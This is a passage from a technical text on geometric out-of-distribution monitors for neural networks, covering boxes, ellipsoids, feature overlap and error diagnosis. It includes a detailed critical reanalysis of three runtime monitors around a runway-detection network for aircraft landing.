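Monitoring several layers also adds limits if every layer must accept the input. When Henzinger and colleagues tried all combinations of the last three hidden layers on MNIST, more layers led to more rejections, but most of the extra rejections were correct. Combining layers caught more novel inputs than any single layer when the network had been trained on only a few of the digits, but the last layer was enough when it had been trained on most of them.

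### One large deviation or many small ones

Boxes and ellipsoids with the same false-alarm rate also miss different inputs. Suppose there are 512 independent Gaussian features with variance 1, so the ellipsoid is a ball, and both monitors reject 5% of ID inputs.

| How the OOD inputs differ | Caught by the ball | Caught by the box |
|---|---|---|
| One feature shifts by 4 standard deviations | 13% | 57% |
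| Every feature shifts by 0.5 standard deviations | 97% | 17% |

To accept 95% of ID inputs, the box must allow each feature to vary by up to 3.89 standard deviations. A shift of 4 in one feature often crosses that limit, but shifts of 0.5 rarely do. The ball limits the sum of the squares of all the features. For ID inputs, this sum has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of 32. A single shift of 4 raises the mean by only 16, while 512 shifts of 0.5 raise it by 128.

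The ball would catch 98% of the inputs with a single large shift if it measured only the feature that shifts. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found a similar effect in real networks. They ran PCA on ID and OOD features together and kept between 32 and 256 components, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average across four ImageNet networks. But a designer needs OOD images to do this, and the components that worked best for one kind of OOD image didn't transfer to others. On one vision transformer, they made detection worse on textures and iNaturalist.

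PCA on the training data alone is more practical, and it can also help scores other than the Mahalanobis distance. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that using a separate subspace for the predicted class improved the PCA reconstruction error in all 32 comparisons on VGG-13 and in 26 of 32 on vision transformers. But it made CTM, the cosine score, significantly worse on VGG-13. Dimension reduction is therefore worth trying, but the designer has to test it with the score the monitor will use.

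### Gaps between clusters and rare inputs

Suppose the good inputs form two clusters on one feature, from −7 to −3 and from 3 to 7. Any convex region that accepts both clusters must also accept 0, so replacing a box with an ellipsoid or an octagon can't exclude the gap between them. The clusters fill 57% of a single interval from −7 to 7. If they are separated in the same way on ten features, they fill less than 0.001% of a single box around both.

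A designer can look for gaps by measuring how far each missed input is from its nearest training vector. If missed inputs are much farther away than good inputs usually are, the region contains too much empty space. Wu and colleagues use clustering coverage to measure how much of a single box the smaller boxes cover. Calculating it exactly takes a lot of computation, so they use bounds instead. Adding up the coverage of the separate boxes gives an upper bound, and subtracting all pairwise overlaps from that sum gives a lower bound. Coverage tends to fall as the number of features rises, so the measure is most useful for comparing clusterings of the same layer. A box half as wide as the single box in every dimension covers 25% of it with two features but only about 0.1% with ten.

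A region that follows the training vectors closely leaves out the gaps, but it may also reject rare inputs that the network handles well. Suppose 990 of 1,000 training vectors are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 10, and the other ten, from images of snow, are spread at random over the interval from 20 to 30. A nearest-neighbour monitor with $k=1$ and a radius of 0.1 accepts practically every common input. For a snow input away from the ends of its interval, the probability that none of the ten stored snow vectors lies within 0.1 is

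$$(1 - 0.02)^{10} \approx 0.82$$

If 1% of inputs show snow, the overall false-alarm rate is only 0.8%, even though the monitor rejects 82% of the good snow inputs. Accepting 95% of them would take a radius of 1.3, which would also extend the region around the common inputs by 1.3 at each end. With $k=11$, the monitor would reject all the snow inputs, because only ten stored vectors are near them. More snow images would help, as would a larger radius for snow alone if the system can detect snow.

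Henzinger and colleagues distinguish false alarms by their distance from the boundary. If a rejected vector is just outside the boundary, the region is too tight and the designer can enlarge it. If it is far outside, they conclude that the training data is insufficient.

### When good and bad inputs have the same features

If the network gives a bad input the same feature vector as a good one, every boundary in that feature space accepts both or rejects both. A confidence threshold does too, because the network computes its confidence from those features. If half of the OOD inputs have features distributed exactly like those of good inputs, and the other half have features far away, any monitor that uses these features and accepts 95% of good inputs will accept at least 47.5% of OOD inputs, whatever the shape of its boundary.

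To show how training can cause this, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. A network can separate cats from airplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, and its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. If its scores for ID images and dogs were Gaussian with the same variance, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect only 6.5% of the dogs.

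Li and colleagues check for overlap by training a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled ID and OOD features and testing it on unseen ones. Even the oracle couldn't clearly separate the hardest OOD images from ImageNet images on any of the four networks. But its boundary is flat, so it can't separate OOD features that surround the ID features, while an ellipsoid can. Li and colleagues therefore go too far in treating the oracle's remaining error as irreducible for every monitor on those features. A designer should also train a small nonlinear classifier. If it succeeds, a different shape may work, but if it also fails with plenty of examples, the features probably overlap.

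They go further and argue that it is a mistake in principle to detect OOD inputs with a network trained only to tell the known classes apart. The high AUROCs on many far OOD sets show that the features such a network learns are often useful in practice, but the dog example shows that ordinary training doesn't guarantee that they will be.

Once a layer loses a distinction between inputs, later layers can't recover it, but earlier layers may still have it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019) proposes reading an early layer because training shapes the last hidden layer to separate the known classes. Yahiaoui and colleagues tested the effect of adding earlier layers to their boxes. The table gives AUROC in percent.

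| Layers in the box | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer only | 92.5 | 90.0 | 83.5 | 79.6 |
| With one convolutional layer | 92.9 | 90.3 | 84.7 | 77.7 |
| With two | 94.5 | 90.7 | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| With three | 95.2 | 90.8 | 90.0 | 77.1 |
| With four | 95.5 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 76.2 |

The extra layers helped least with near OOD images, although these are the ones most likely to overlap with good inputs in the last hidden layer. Switching the monitor to a neighbouring layer may change little. Wu and colleagues tested BAM on the detector's last two fully connected layers, with KITTI as the training data. They describe the last layer as the weaker choice, but it missed fewer OOD objects in four of the six comparisons. The two layers never differed by much more than 2 percentage points.

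If no layer separates the inputs, the monitor needs another signal, such as a second sensor or the previous frame. *Are all outliers alike?* (2021) argues that no single signature detects every kind of outlier and proposes combining several. But each extra check can add false alarms. If two independent checks each reject 5% of good inputs, a monitor that requires both to accept rejects 9.75% of them. The designer can also retrain the network with dogs as a separate class, so that it learns to distinguish them from cats.

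### Tracing errors to their cause

The checks below need held-out inputs with known answers, including some that the monitor wrongly accepted.

| Pattern of errors | Likely geometric cause | Check | Change to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed inputs have every feature in range but in unusual combinations | Empty corners of a box | Compare their Mahalanobis distances with those of good inputs | Rotate the features with PCA, use more boxes, or use an ellipsoid |
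| Good inputs overstep a few limits by small amounts, mostly in small clusters | Too many limits for the amount of training data | Compare the average number of limits overstepped with $2d/(n+1)$ | Use fewer clusters or features, widen the boxes, or allow a few oversteps |
| Missed inputs lie between groups of training vectors | A convex region that covers a gap | Measure the distance to the nearest training vector, then split the class into more clusters | Fit a separate region to each cluster |
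| False alarms are concentrated in one rare condition | A region that follows sparse training data too closely | Calculate the false-alarm rate for each condition | Collect more examples, or set a separate threshold for that condition |
| Missed inputs differ strongly in a few directions but have ordinary total distances | Irrelevant features that hide the difference | Recompute the score on fewer PCA components | Reduce the dimensions, or add limits on single features |
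| Missed inputs lie among good ones, and changing the shape doesn't help | Overlapping features | Train linear and nonlinear classifiers to separate the two groups, and test them on new examples | Use another layer or another signal, or retrain the network |

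## Worked example: three monitors for runway detection

Dario and colleagues put three monitors around a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. A landing system would use the runway's place in the image to estimate the aircraft's position. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) explains that such a system could help on future flights with only one pilot, who may not be able to handle every task during landing.

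All three monitors have box-shaped acceptance regions, but the boxes limit different measurements. The study therefore mostly compares choices of measurement, since the shape is roughly the same for all three.

### The detector and its data

*LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere et al., 2023) presents the dataset of the same name, which is short for Landing Approach Runway Detection. Most of the images come from Google Earth Studio, which renders views from satellite imagery. The paper also defines a "landing cone", a set of ranges for the aircraft's position and attitude during an approach.

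Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (64%) lay inside this cone, and Dario and colleagues dropped the rest. The cone limits six parameters, so many images can fall outside it even if each parameter is usually in range. If the parameters varied independently, each would need to be in range only about 93% of the time for 64% of images to pass all six limits. The remaining images were split into a training set of 6,410 from 22 runways and a validation set of 1,458 from five others. The nominal test set has 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways, and Dario and colleagues did not filter it by the cone.

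The detector is YOLOv5-n, a small version of a fast object detector, fine-tuned for 20 passes through the training data. It draws rectangles around possible runways and reports those with a confidence above 0.695. The detector is wrong on an image if it misses the runway or reports a rectangle that doesn't match it. A reported rectangle matches if the area it shares with the runway's true rectangle is at least 0.7 of the area the two cover together. By this standard, the detector is wrong on 20.2% of the nominal test images.

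### Three boxes in series

The first monitor, which Dario and colleagues call the ODD monitor, checks the landing cone. It reads the aircraft's position and attitude from other sensors and rejects the image if any value is out of range:

| Parameter | Accepted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the runway's centreline | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
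| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw, relative to the runway | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

The full ODD also requires clear daylight, standard runway markings and an unobstructed view. The monitor checks none of these, because the dataset's records cover little beyond position, attitude and an estimated time of day.

The second monitor looks at the image itself. It follows Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, who built a similar one for a drone that looks for people on a landing pad. It reduces each image to four numbers between 0 and 1. Brightness is the average grey value and saturation the average strength of colour. Edge amount is the share of pixels that respond clearly to an edge filter. Entropy measures how widely the pixels spread over the 256 grey levels,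 so it is low when contrast is low:

$$H = -\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=0}^{255} p(i)\,\log_2 p(i)$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of pixels with grey value $i$. For each property, Dario and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a beta distribution) to the training images and cut off the extremes at a quantile such as 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any of the four numbers falls outside its limits.

The third monitor uses feature boxes like those Henzinger and colleagues introduced. For each rectangle the detector reports, the monitor checks the logit vector from the last layer before the output against boxes around the logits of correct training detections.

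The system uses the detector's output only if all three monitors accept. The first two monitors don't need the detector, so they run before it, and if either rejects an image, the detector doesn't process it. The order affects the amount of computation but not which images are accepted. If the measurements used by all three monitors are combined into one vector, the set of vectors they accept is a union of boxes.

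### Results on ordinary images

The table gives percentages of the nominal test images. Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost are the published figures, and the last three columns are calculated from them. "Random" is the safety gain from rejecting the same share of images at random.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Random | Error rate among accepted images |
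|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Cone | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 20.5 | 4.1 | 19.6 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.1 | 3.9 | 19.9 |
| Feature boxes | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 10.6 | 2.1 | 18.1 |
| Cone and image properties | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 34.9 | 7.0 | 19.5 |
| Cone and feature boxes | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 27.7 | 5.6 | 17.6 |
| Image properties and feature boxes | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 27.3 | 5.5 | 18.0 |
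| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 40.8 | 8.2 | 17.7 |

Together, the three monitors reject 40.8% of the images and catch about half of the detector's errors. These caught errors amount to 9.7% of all images, compared with 8.2% if the same number of images were rejected at random. The error rate among the accepted images is 17.7%, only slightly lower than the 20.2% without monitors.

Nearly all the advantage over random rejection comes from the feature boxes, which catch almost twice as many errors as chance would. The cone monitor catches errors on about 102 images, where chance would give 92, and the image-property monitor on about 91, where chance would give 85. Differences that small could easily be luck, especially because the test set averages 28 similar images per runway.

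Adding the image-property monitor to the other two is hard to justify on these images. It rejects another 13.1% of them and catches errors on another 2.3%. The error rate among the images that the other two monitors accepted was 17.6%, so rejecting the same number of those images at random would also have caught errors on about 2.3%.

Dario and colleagues' evidence that the three monitors complement each other is weak. They point out that the monitors' combined gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains. But three monitors with the same individual gains and statistically independent correct rejections would together catch errors on 10.2% of images. The real ones caught 9.7%, so there is no sign that each specialises in errors the others miss.

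The cone monitor's poor result contrasts with the flight tests of Torens and colleagues. When they kept only the images taken inside their drone's ODD, the share of detections that were real people rose from 74% to 96%, and the share of people detected rose from 51% to 87%. But they deliberately flew far outside the limits, such as at 80 metres against a limit of 50, or with the camera tilted by 45° against a limit of 10°. In the runway data, the error rate is 22.4% outside the cone and 19.6% inside it. The edge of the cone marks where an aircraft should be on approach, and the detector doesn't get much worse just beyond it.

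### Errors with no features to check

Many of the detector's errors probably give the feature boxes nothing to read. Every test image contains exactly one runway, and the detector finds 78.1% of them, so it misses the runway in 21.9% of images. Of the rectangles it reports, 86.9% are correct, which means that wrong rectangles can appear in at most 11.8% of images. In at least 10% of images, then, the detector missed the runway and reported nothing at all. (The 21.9% doesn't quite fit the published error rate of 20.2%, which should be at least as high. Starting from 20.2% gives at least 8%.)

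When the detector reports no rectangle in an image, the monitor has no logits to compare with its boxes. Dario and colleagues don't describe what the monitor does in this case, but it must accept most of these images, because its safety gain was 4.0% and rejecting them all would have made it at least 8%.

A far simpler monitor would reject the output whenever the aircraft is on approach and the detector reports no runway. Such an output is always wrong, so this monitor would catch errors on 8% to 10% of the test images, about as many as the three monitors catch together, with no false alarms. It would add little, because the missing rectangle already shows that the landing system has no position to use. A misplaced rectangle is more dangerous. The feature boxes catch at least a third of the errors that come with a rectangle while rejecting 8.3% of correct outputs, which looks better than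 their results in the table.

### Results on altered images

Dario and colleagues then altered the test images in five ways at three strengths each, which gave 15 versions of the whole test set. They tested two of the monitors on these versions and left out the cone monitor, because the alterations don't change the aircraft's recorded position and so can't affect that monitor's decisions.

The next table shows their results converted to percentages. A monitor does better than random rejection when its "caught" figure is higher than its "rejected" figure.

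| Alteration | Strength | Images with errors | Image properties: rejected | Errors caught | Feature boxes: rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Small | 28.1 | 81 | 85 | 15 | 23 |
| Brightness | Medium | 45.1 | 98 | 99 | 22 | 28 |
| Brightness | Large | 60.5 | 100 | 100 | 30 | 34 |
| Defocus blur | Small | 24.6 | 34 | 30 | 14 | 22 |
| Defocus blur | Medium | 42.1 | 100 | 100 | 21 | 22 |
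| Defocus blur | Large | 61.6 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 21 |
| Fog | Small | 24.2 | 40 | 37 | 13 | 21 |
| Fog | Medium | 26.1 | 79 | 76 | 14 | 22 |
| Fog | Large | 29.3 | 95 | 96 | 17 | 27 |
| Frosted blur | Small | 27.2 | 20 | 19 | 14 | 18 |
| Frosted blur | Medium | 38.6 | 19 | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| Frosted blur | Large | 40.7 | 72 | 70 | 19 | 20 |
| Gaussian noise | Small | 31.9 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 12 |
| Gaussian noise | Medium | 60.0 | 100 | 100 | 18 | 6 |
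| Gaussian noise | Large | 81.6 | 100 | 100 | 13 | 6 |

Under medium Gaussian noise, the image-property monitor has a residual hazard of zero because it rejects every image, including the 40% on which the detector is right. Under small noise, it rejects 99.8% of images, although the detector is right on more than two thirds of them.

Within any one row, this monitor never beats random rejection by more than four percentage points, and in six rows it does worse. It can identify noisy images but not which of them the detector gets wrong. That is still useful when noisy and ordinary images are mixed. If a tenth of all images had medium noise, the monitor would reject 27% of the mixture and catch errors on 9.7% of it, compared with 6.6% for random rejection. The monitor helps much less with medium fog, because fog raises the detector's error rate only from 20.2% to 26.1%, and three quarters of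 the monitor's rejections are false alarms.

The feature boxes beat chance in ten of the 15 rows but fail badly on noise. At medium strength they reject 37% of the correct outputs and only 6% of the wrong ones. Dario and colleagues attribute this to the monitor's dependence on the network, which the noise also disturbs. A more specific reason may be that noise mostly makes the detector miss the runway altogether. Images with wrong outputs would then have no logits to check, while every image with a correct output has some, so the monitor would reject mainly correct outputs, as it does here.

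The paper concludes that image-property monitors should first filter out clearly altered images and leave the finer decisions to the feature boxes. The figures support this for strong noise and blur. For ordinary images and light fog, however, the image-property monitors reject a great many good images and catch almost no more errors than rejecting images at random would.

### What another shape could have changed

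A box around the landing cone limits each parameter separately, so it can't account for how they combine. An aircraft 4° to one side of the centreline with a yaw of 10° may have the runway 6° or 14° away from the camera's axis, depending on which way it points. A sloping limit on the two angles together could accept the first case and reject the second. EASA's definition, which Torens and colleagues quote, allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another, so it permits such a limit. Whether the limit would help depends on where inside the cone the detector fails, which the published totals don't show. *LARD 2.0* (2026) introduces a detection metric that uses the ODD's structure, and breaking down the results in a similar way would be a sensible first step.

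For the image properties, Torens and colleagues also used the Mahalanobis distance, which turns the box into an ellipsoid. This was unnecessary for detecting the blur in their test with three layers of transparent tape over the drone's camera. The edge amount fell to 0.01 or less, compared with at least 0.1 in the other flights, while the other three properties barely changed. A single limit on edges would therefore have caught every blurred image. An ellipsoid might reject odd combinations of brightness and contrast that the box accepts, or accept some good images that the box rejects near its sides. But the monitor's near-random results within each row suggest that these four properties hold little information about which images the detector gets wrong, and changing the boundary's shape cannot add information.

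Other shapes are more promising on the logits, at least for misplaced rectangles. Ellipsoids or a learned boundary might separate misplaced rectangles from correct ones better than boxes do, but no shape helps when the detector misses a runway.

The monitor needs a different input to catch those errors. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, monitor a network that locates the runway's corners. The network divides each image into 256 patches and computes a feature vector for every patch, whether or not there is a runway in it. They break these vectors down into 512 recurring directions, record which are active, and train a linear classifier, which has a flat boundary, on the result. The classifier uses only 34 of the 512 directions and reaches an AUROC of 96%. That figure comes from an artificial test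 set and a different network, so it is weak evidence of how well the same monitor would work on Dario and colleagues' detector, but the monitor would at least have an input for every image.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a fault check from satellite navigation instead of using regions in feature space. The check examines the residuals left after the system fits a position to its measurements, and rejects outputs that are inconsistent with one another.

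### Availability and the limits of the study

Dario and colleagues judge that their monitors leave too little availability for safety-critical systems. With all three in place, the system loses 39% of the detector's correct outputs on ordinary images. However, Dario and colleagues treat each image separately, while a landing system receives a stream of them. Losing scattered frames may do little harm, but an aircraft that leaves the cone is likely to stay outside it for many frames in a row. Torens and colleagues plan for this by showing the pilot how many images the monitor has filtered out in the last 30 seconds, so that the pilot can decide whether to continue.

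The study tests one small detector, on synthetic images only. LARD includes 103 hand-labelled images from real landings, but Dario and colleagues left them out because the detector was trained on synthetic images. The fog and noise are also artificial. A stronger detector would make fewer errors, so a monitor with the same false-alarm rate would improve safety less.

The overlap criterion also affects every figure. A predicted rectangle of the right size fails the 0.7 threshold once it is off to one side by 18% of its width, while the more usual threshold of 0.5 allows an error of up to a third. For a runway ten pixels wide, these limits are 1.8 and 3.3 pixels. The strict limit is reasonable for landing, since Valentin and colleagues note that errors above two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres. With a looser threshold, some correct rejections in these tables would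 become false alarms, and some missed detections would become correct acceptances.
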